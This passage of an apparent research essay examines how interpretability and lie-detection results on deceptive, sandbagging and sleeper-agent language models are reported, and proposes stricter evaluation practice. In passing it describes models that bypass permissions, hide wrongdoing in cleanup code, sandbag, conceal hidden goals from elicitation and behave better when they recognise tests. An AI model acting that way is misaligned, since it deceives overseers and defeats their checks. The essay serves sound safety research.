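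One researcher on the best team found the crucial training documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse autoencoder features it activated until one led to texts about reward-model biases. Anthropic first thought this had extracted knowledge that the model was hiding, but then ran an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, with the same sentence and found the texts just as easily.

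The autoencoder did better than searching the data when the investigation started from a symptom, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the data for such a recipe returned only more recipes, while the features active as the model wrote one included some for reward-model biases. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the chocolate to appear. But Anthropic already knew the cause when it ran this comparison, and it concluded that its work "doesn't tell us if interpretability provides value for alignment audits in practice".

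VentureBeat covered the research under a headline promising a discovery that "could save us from rogue AI", but the article explained that the three successful teams had the weights and training data, and quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who said the problem was not solved. Samuel Marks, a lead author, was more confident about the models of the time: "we think we could probably catch it in all the cases". One of the four teams had missed the only flaw in the game, so Marks may have been thinking of auditors with full access. An online digest of an article by the journalist Benj Edwards wrongly credits "four independent teams" with finding the objective, though the mistake may be the digest's and not Edwards's.

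The following month, Anthropic's chief executive described the game in a widely read essay. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, wrote that "multiple blue teams succeeded" and that some of them "productively applied interpretability tools". Both statements are accurate, and Amodei made clear that a red team had introduced the flaw on purpose. Several other conditions disappeared:

| Condition | Announcement | VentureBeat | Amodei |
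|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw was deliberate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data mattered | Yes | In part | No |
| One team failed | Yes | Yes | No |
| The teams received one symptom | Yes | No | No |
| Text search could match the autoencoder | Yes | No | No |

Amodei presented the game as practical experience and added that the methods still had to scale. But he cited "interpretability-based testing of models", along with work on tracing circuits, as a reason to feel that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He also stated Anthropic's goal of having interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The missing conditions matter for that goal because a game with a single flaw, which documents in the training data happened to explain, gives little idea of what share of problems a tool would find.

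The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argued that interpretability could be a "front-line defense" against vulnerabilities in advanced AI. In support, it quoted Amodei's statement that every advance in the field "quantitatively increases our ability to look inside models". Amodei had given examples but had not measured the increase. The passage offers policymakers a chief executive's endorsement, but no experiment whose conditions they could check.

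### The sleeper-agent probes

Anthropic titled its 2024 post on the probes *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. In the opening summary, it reported AUROC scores above 99% but called it "an important open question" whether the result would hold for models that became deceptive naturally. Further down, it wrote that its sleeper-agent research "provides little information about what deceptively aligned models might look like" if they arose that way. Readers who saw only the title would have missed this limitation. Treutlein and colleagues avoided the problem in 2026 with a title that limits the claim to catching an "overt" saboteur through auditing.

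John Burden, the main scriptwriter for the explanatory video *AI Sleeper Agents*, strengthened Anthropic's claim in two places. Anthropic had written that a model acting deceptively may find it very hard to avoid "thinking" about deception, but the script says such a model "has to think about deception". The script also calls the probe "a reliable way to detect sleeper agents and keep them in check", although Anthropic had tested only detection. The caveats come later in the video, including the possibility that the signal was an artefact of how Anthropic inserted the backdoors.

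The probes' reputation then shaped how people read contrary evidence. A forum post about a later paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, calls Anthropic's work a "really important step in detecting sleeper agents". According to the post, the new paper "challenges the conclusion" because it finds that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception. Anthropic had left that question open, so the new paper contradicts only the popular version of its result.

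All these changes of wording are documented, but their causes and effects are mostly guesswork. Amodei was writing for a general audience and gave the game one paragraph, which may be enough to explain what he left out. None of these works measures what its readers came to believe, so any claim that the retellings changed public opinion, funding or policy is speculation.

### Interpretability in system cards

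A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model and what it found. Karvonen and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, write that the company frequently uses tools like those they tested with CHIVE in its system cards. The tools they tested helped auditors find planted flaws, but added nothing beyond reading the transcript when nobody had planted the behaviour.

The claims in system cards usually concern what a model believed, whereas CHIVE tested what would have changed its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues cite two recent claims, one that a model thought it was legitimate to get around its permissions, and another that a model knew its cleanup code hid what it had done wrong. They argue that such statements often imply a causal claim. The first is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions had it thought the bypass illegitimate. They consider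 tool outputs only "suggestive evidence" for claims of this kind. Changing the prompt or the activations would be a better test, though they concede that it is often hard to change only the supposed cause.

Another difficulty is that researchers often take their readings after the model has acted, and a representation of a past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive.

Karvonen and colleagues also report that most case studies in system cards have no comparison with reading the transcript alone. Without one, a reader generally cannot tell whether a tool uncovered the concealment or repeated what the model's visible reasoning already suggested. Repetition provides some corroboration but is weaker evidence for the tool's usefulness. They recommend that future investigations state which information came from the transcript and which came only from the tool.

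Investigators may also concentrate on cases where the output was unusually specific or surprising. Such cases could contain more signal than the average one in CHIVE, but anyone who looks through enough outputs will find a few striking ones by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of error to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper also cites work in which probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The "MRI for AI" that Amodei hopes for would need the statistical safeguards that researchers had to add to brain imaging.

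Anthropic is less cautious on its interpretability research page, where it writes that its techniques make it "easier to detect unsafe behavior or dishonest reasoning". Its examples include natural-language autoencoders, one of the tools that gave no benefit in CHIVE. Auditing games support the claim for planted flaws. For other behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that their results neither validate nor invalidate the practical uses.

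Interventions can provide better evidence than readings. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They could measure this change in behaviour directly, but could not have found it by reading the original transcripts. Such an experiment still needs a control with other directions, because steering can itself produce odd behaviour, such as the false confessions in AuditBench.

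### Doubts within the field

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, responded to Amodei's essay with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The argument for that view is that a capable deceptive model can output whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder.

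Nanda objects that this holds the two approaches to different standards. White-box tools also produce errors, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception cannot easily show that they have not missed it. He suggests roughly defining "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He expects neither white-box nor black-box methods to reach that level against superintelligence without a breakthrough. He would still use interpretability as one safeguard among several, because its mistakes may differ from those of the others.

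One commenter suggested that artificial test models might also make black-box methods look more effective than they are. Asking a model about its goals, or starting its answer for it, may work well in papers because researchers put much less effort into giving their test models a friendly manner than companies put into their products. Nanda agreed in principle. The replication of the auditing game gives this worry some support, since two ways of getting the model to reveal its aim stopped working once the model had learned to conceal that aim.

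In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to solving more immediate safety problems. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few active features. They did not know how much error would be acceptable, so they could learn little from better scores. They learned more from concrete tasks. For example, they predicted that autoencoder probes would generalise better, then tested this and found it mostly false.

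The team now advises researchers to choose a "proxy task" and to ask whether success on it would persuade them that they were closer to their goal. Finding a planted flaw is a poor proxy task if that flaw is much easier to find than the flaws that matter.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey stresses growing demand for such work, whereas the DeepMind team emphasised slow progress. Investigators have real incidents to explain, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Researchers plant the behaviours in auditing games but did not plant these, so success in the games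 may not predict how well the tools will explain real incidents.

Lindsey also expects written reasoning to become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If transcripts reveal less, reading them will become a weaker baseline, and white-box tools could add more over that baseline even without improving. The CHIVE comparison cannot settle this because it used much less capable models.

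### Negative results read too broadly

People also drop the qualifications when they repeat doubts about interpretability. Robert Wiblin introduced a podcast interview with Nanda by reporting that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In an excerpt from the interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda asks listeners not to conclude that "we should massively scale down our investment in mech interp". A long-sceptical commenter called the DeepMind team's change of direction "entirely foreseeable", as though it settled the matter. But Nanda, Engels and colleagues had written that they could not rule out success with more time and investment, and that they were not calling ambitious work useless.

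Nanda made a mistake of this kind himself. He originally framed his post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. When he reread Amodei's essay, he saw that it did not explicitly make that claim, so he changed the framing and apologised.

Some disputes about the field's value have little to do with detection. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts calls it unfair to suggest that interpretability has produced no major innovations. One of his examples is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. Someone who doubts that interpretability can expose hidden goals could accept that example without changing their mind. Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher quoted in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, calls interpretability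 "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. A low score for one detector would not establish this judgement about interpretability's place among other safeguards.

Detector results are easy to overinterpret because it is hard to tell a failed detector from a missing signal. In the clearest documented case, Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heat maps do not reveal an unknown spurious signal, but Cardozo and colleagues later contradicted that conclusion using classifiers.

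With lie detectors, the danger is more hypothetical, because the researchers published the results needed to avoid it. Jayabahu reported a second probe that detected the truth his first had missed, and Cooney and colleagues gave the Apollo probe's AUROC as well as its near-chance balanced accuracy. A retelling that kept only the worse result would make the signal seem absent. Doubtful labels can mislead in the same direction, because a sincere answer mislabeled as a lie counts as a miss when the detector doesn't flag it.

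## How to report such results and how much weight to give them

Oracle results are useful as long as readers know that the method was given extra information. They can provide evidence against a method, show that a signal exists, help researchers find their own mistakes, and allow fair comparisons between methods. These uses don't require the method to work without the extra information.

### Drawing conclusions from a ceiling

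If a method fails even when given the answers, it will probably fail without them. Adebayo and colleagues could reject heat maps as a way to detect a blurred background because the maps did badly even when the image contained the blur. A poor result with the answers supplied can save a team from running a more realistic test.

However, a ceiling can also be low because the researchers trained the supervised model badly. Two studies of lie detectors show that the choice of probe and training data can matter a lot, although their scores were not ceilings. Cooney and colleagues found that probes did poorly on models trained to lie, but Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on several of the same models with a larger, non-linear probe trained on broader data. The earlier scores were therefore stronger evidence against those particular probes than against probes in general.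 Researchers can check for this problem by plotting the score against the amount of training data. If the score is still rising, they have not reached the ceiling. The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues used to monitor agents for hidden tasks were still improving at about 153,000 training examples.

Fitting a new probe for every condition can also produce misleadingly low scores. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different system prompts and fitted a probe to its honest conversations under each one. When he tested the probes on conversations with rivals, their AUROCs for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as though some prompts had reversed how the model represented the truth. But a single probe, fitted under another prompt and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. Papers that compare prompts or models should therefore report results from a fixed probe as well as from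 refitted ones.

A high ceiling shows that the data contain a usable signal, which is a reason to look for a way to extract it without labels, but it doesn't show how hard that will be. The signal may also be something trivial that happens to match the labels. For example, a check for denials of knowledge scored 0.916 on Liars' Bench. If the intended user can label the data, as a company can with harmful prompts, the reported ceiling is a realistic score for that user.

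Known answers also help with debugging. Cooney and colleagues found the error in the Apollo probe's threshold because they tried to reproduce a published detection rate on labelled lies. Anyone testing a backdoor scanner should first use the trigger to confirm that the backdoor works, because otherwise a miss may be due to a faulty backdoor rather than the scanner.

### Rankings when every method has the same help

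A comparison between methods can be fair even if all the scores are too high, as long as the extra information helps each method about equally. In October 2026, Fregonara and colleagues reported evidence of this from their 36,000 trained models. On each of five benchmarks, they ranked eight architectures twice, once with settings chosen on validation data and once with settings chosen on the test data.

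Averaged over 30 runs, the rankings from tuning on test data and tuning on validation data were identical on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, one pair of neighbouring architectures swapped places. Those pairs differed by only 0.30 and 0.14 percentage points, far less than the ordinary variation between runs, and the top architecture never changed. But when the researchers tuned one architecture on test data and the others on validation data, 18 of the 40 entries moved up at least one place. Results tuned on test data can therefore be compared with one another, but not with a baseline that was not tuned on test data.

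The rankings were less stable within single runs. Tuning every architecture on the test data reversed the order of an average of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 possible pairs. Drawing new data and settings reversed about twice as many, so reporting only one run is a bigger problem than tuning on the test data.

The finding may not carry over to interpretability, for three reasons. First, its validation and test data came from the same source. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested models on data from new sources, the selection method changed which training method did better. With ordinary selection, ordinary training was more accurate than invariant risk minimization, a method meant to ignore misleading patterns (67.0% to 66.0%), but with oracle selection it was slightly less accurate (68.9% to 69.2%). The reversal came entirely from one dataset, in which the relationship between image and label changes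 from one source to another. On that dataset, oracle selection raised accuracy by 18.4 points for invariant risk minimization and 6.5 points for ordinary training.

Nagarsekar and colleagues measured how well the ranking of 48 candidate models on validation data predicted their ranking in deployment. On tasks involving small molecules, the rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77, even when the deployment data differed from the training data. On two protein tasks it was 0.01 and −0.10, so the validation ranking did not help predict the deployment ranking. A validation ranking can remain informative when the data changes, but researchers cannot tell from the validation data alone whether it has. Safety researchers have the same problem when they rank tools on planted flaws and hope the ranking will hold for other flaws.

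Another reason is that Fregonara and colleagues gave every architecture the same 30 attempts. A sparse autoencoder with tens of thousands of features has far more chances to match by luck than a probe with a few possible layers. Finally, labels may supply information that one method lacks and another doesn't need. CCS, for example, needs outside information to tell which of its two groups of statements is true, whereas a method that asks the model directly does not.

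### Stating who knew what

Other fields have conventions for declaring such help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that every method include a procedure for choosing its settings, and that researchers label oracle selection as such and state how they limited access to the test data. They suggested that adding random noise to each reported accuracy could replace a limit on the number of attempts. *WOODS* (2022), a time-series benchmark, follows the same approach. It labels its oracle methods, limits them to one evaluation on the test data per training run and, for its real-world datasets, uses an oracle method alongside ordinary selection.

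Researchers who study adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, state in a threat model whether the attacker knows the model's weights and defences or can see only its outputs. Giving the attacker more knowledge makes the test harder for the defence. In interpretability, the extra knowledge usually helps the detector and makes its test easier, so declaring it is even more important.

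Interpretability papers could do this with a short table that names the intended user and lists what the researchers knew at each stage. The example below covers the three trainable detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested on models trained to lie. Its intended user is a developer's safety team that has the model's weights but does not know what the model is hiding.

| Stage | What the researchers used | Would the user have it? |
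|---|---|---|
| Training | Examples labelled according to whether the instructions called for honesty or lying, collected afresh for each model | Yes, if the model will lie on instruction |
| Tuning | About 3,000 labelled examples of honesty and lying on instruction to choose settings; ordinary answers to set the threshold | Yes |
| Running | Questions about each model's hidden behaviour, written by people who knew it | No |
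| Scoring | Knowledge of the planted behaviour; written reasoning that revealed the belief | Not needed to use the detectors |

The condition in the first row matters in practice. Cooney and colleagues had to leave out a fourteenth model because it did not lie consistently enough to provide training data. A safety team with such a model could not train these detectors on it.

The questions are the most important privileged information, because the user would have to guess what to ask about. Most of the answers would change for an outside auditor with only a chat window, because that auditor could not train a probe.

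Filling in the table also reveals smaller choices. Cooney and colleagues tried three wordings of the Did-You-Lie question, two training sets for the Apollo probe and two versions of the unrelated-questions classifier. In each case, their main results use the version with the highest median score on the same instructed lies they used for testing, though its lead over the alternatives was only 0.03 to 0.05. Choosing versions this way could slightly inflate the scores on instructed lies, and therefore the gap, but they did not use the trained lies to choose. They disclosed all of this, but readers have to piece it together from the main text and several appendices.

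### Designing the realistic test

Papers should report the oracle score, the realistic score and a simple baseline side by side, on the same metric. Nagarsekar and colleagues show why the baseline matters. On one enzyme task, choosing models by a measure of their internal activity instead of by validation error gave lower prediction errors in all 20 repetitions. But in the typical chosen network, 99.8% of the units were inactive, and it predicted almost the same value for every variant of the enzyme. After the researchers removed collapsed networks like this one, 18 of the 20 repetitions had no candidate that did better than always predicting the training average. The selection method had appeared to succeed because a constant guess was very hard to beat on this task.

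The test should include clean models, meaning those with no hidden behavior, preferably from several families. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.1 8B falsely confessed on six of them and Llama 3.3 70B on three, while Gemma 3 27B and two open-weight OpenAI models never did. An auditor who measured false confessions only on Gemma would trust a confession from Llama far too much. Some of the clean models should also have odd but harmless behaviors, like those that confused the auditors in the UK sandbagging game.

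Even a clean model may have flaws that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove existing quirks from the model they built AuditBench on, so their agent could find a real problem and still fail the audit. Researchers should check a sample of the apparent false alarms by hand before counting them as errors.

Researchers should use several kinds of model organism and report the results for each kind separately, because an average can hide the fact that a tool works on only one kind. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with a single training method could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets.

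The models used to develop a tool should not count towards its final score. AuditBench only partly meets this standard, because its overall averages include the 12 models that its designers set aside for tuning. Leaving them out would reduce the test set from 56 models to 44. The six behaviours of those 12 models also appear in 12 further models with stronger concealment training. A strict separation would exclude these too, leaving 32 models and eight behaviours. The paper gives results for every model, so readers can recalculate the averages.

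### How often a flag is right

A detector's recall is the share of lies that it catches. Recall and the false positive rate do not tell a user how often a flag is right, because that also depends on how common lies are:

share of flags that are right = (recall × share of lies) ÷ (recall × share of lies + false positive rate × share of honest answers)

In their most striking test, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported 94% recall with 3% false positives. If half of the answers are lies, as in many test sets, the result is:

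(0.94 × 0.5) ÷ (0.94 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.5) ≈ 97%

With the same detector and rarer lies, the share falls quickly:

| Share of answers that are lies | Correct flags per million answers | False alarms per million answers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 470,000 | 15,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 94,000 | 27,000 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,400 | 29,700 | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 940 | 29,970 | 3% |

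The same arithmetic applies to an auditor who does not know what a model is hiding. Suppose the auditor lists 1,000 possible hidden goals, one of which is real, and asks the model about each. The detector would probably flag the real goal along with about 30 others. The researchers avoided this problem in the published tests by asking about a goal they already knew.

A flag that is right 3% of the time can still be useful, because the auditor has about 31 goals to investigate instead of 1,000. A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags to about 50% if its errors were independent of the first detector's, but two probes trained on similar data would probably make correlated errors.

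If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, a detector with 94% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.094% for half of its flags to be right. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 3,200 independent honest answers without a single false alarm. Cooney and colleagues used 80 control questions for the models with a hidden belief about gender and 50 for those that deliberately failed at mathematics. That is enough to compare detectors, but far too few to measure such a low rate.

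Papers should also state the unit for each rate they report. *AgentDecept* gives false positives per turn but detections per run, and a run can have many turns. At a 2% false positive rate per turn, a detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation together caught 35.9% of the deceptive runs, despite an AUROC of 0.943. If false alarms were independent across turns, an innocent run of 20 turns would have a 33% chance of at least one at that rate (1 − 0.98²⁰). Recall at a stated false positive rate is more informative than AUROC for a user who has to act on flags, but only if recall and the false positive rate use the same unit.

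#### When the detector finds nothing

Safety teams may also want to use a detector to clear a model. Cooney and colleagues distinguish the "weak hope" that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several from the "strong hope" that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. One such claim would be that there is at least a 95% chance a model does not believe it has a particular goal.

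Suppose an auditor starts out thinking it equally likely that a model has a certain goal or not. The model denies having it, and the detector does not flag the denial. With 94% recall and 3% false positives, the chance that the model has the goal falls from 50% to:

(0.06 × 0.5) ÷ (0.06 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.5) ≈ 5.8%

Even this very good result falls just short of the 95% standard, and it comes from a single pair of models. Across the eight models that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained or borrowed, median recall was 40% at a 2% false positive rate. At that recall, a negative result would reduce the chance only from 50% to 38%. For the model that deliberately failed at mathematics, where recall was 5%, the chance would stay at about 49%. An auditor who does not know which of these models the suspect model resembles should not put much weight on a negative result.

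A flag is stronger evidence and, at the median, would raise the chance from 50% to about 95%. Current detectors are therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate than for reaching a final conclusion, provided users can set the threshold correctly.

### Cost, scarce examples and guesswork

Researchers can reasonably use tests that require fewer resources while developing a tool, as long as they also test the finished tool realistically on new models. The main AuditBench comparison took 11,648 audits (13 settings × 56 models × 16 runs), and Sheshadri and colleagues write that running full audits for every design decision would have been impractical. During development they used less demanding tests, including one that gave a judge the correct answer.

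Many of the other improvements take little work. A disclosure table is quick to write, and testing a finished detector on clean models usually needs no further training. Building varied model organisms takes a lot of work, but other teams can reuse them. Cooney and colleagues released theirs, so Hollinsworth and colleagues could test a new detector on seven of them within months.

A harder problem is that researchers have almost no real examples of highly capable models with hidden goals. Some substitutes occur naturally, such as the false answers Chinese models give on political subjects, but these may differ greatly from the lies that matter most. Cooney and colleagues point out that even catching a model deceiving people would not give researchers a principled way to predict how other or more capable models would behave.

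One proposal is a game in which one team builds deceptive models and another tries to catch them without too many false alarms. The rules should not make detection easier than it would be in real use. The builders will have far less computing power than a company training a leading model, but the rules could compensate by letting them train their models directly against the detector. Nobody knows whether that would be enough. A capable model might also recognise that it is in a game and lie more clumsily than it would elsewhere, which would make the detector look better than it is.

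The last objection is that a "realistic" setting is a guess. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which of their training methods best matches the difficulty of auditing future models. Researchers can rely less on this guess by testing several plausible settings and reporting all the results. Readers can then see whether a tool works in every setting, which makes the choice matter less, or depends on a particular one.

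A test can also be unrealistically hard, for example if researchers withhold a clean earlier version of the model that the developer's safety team would have. They should therefore decide who would use the method before they decide what information to withhold.
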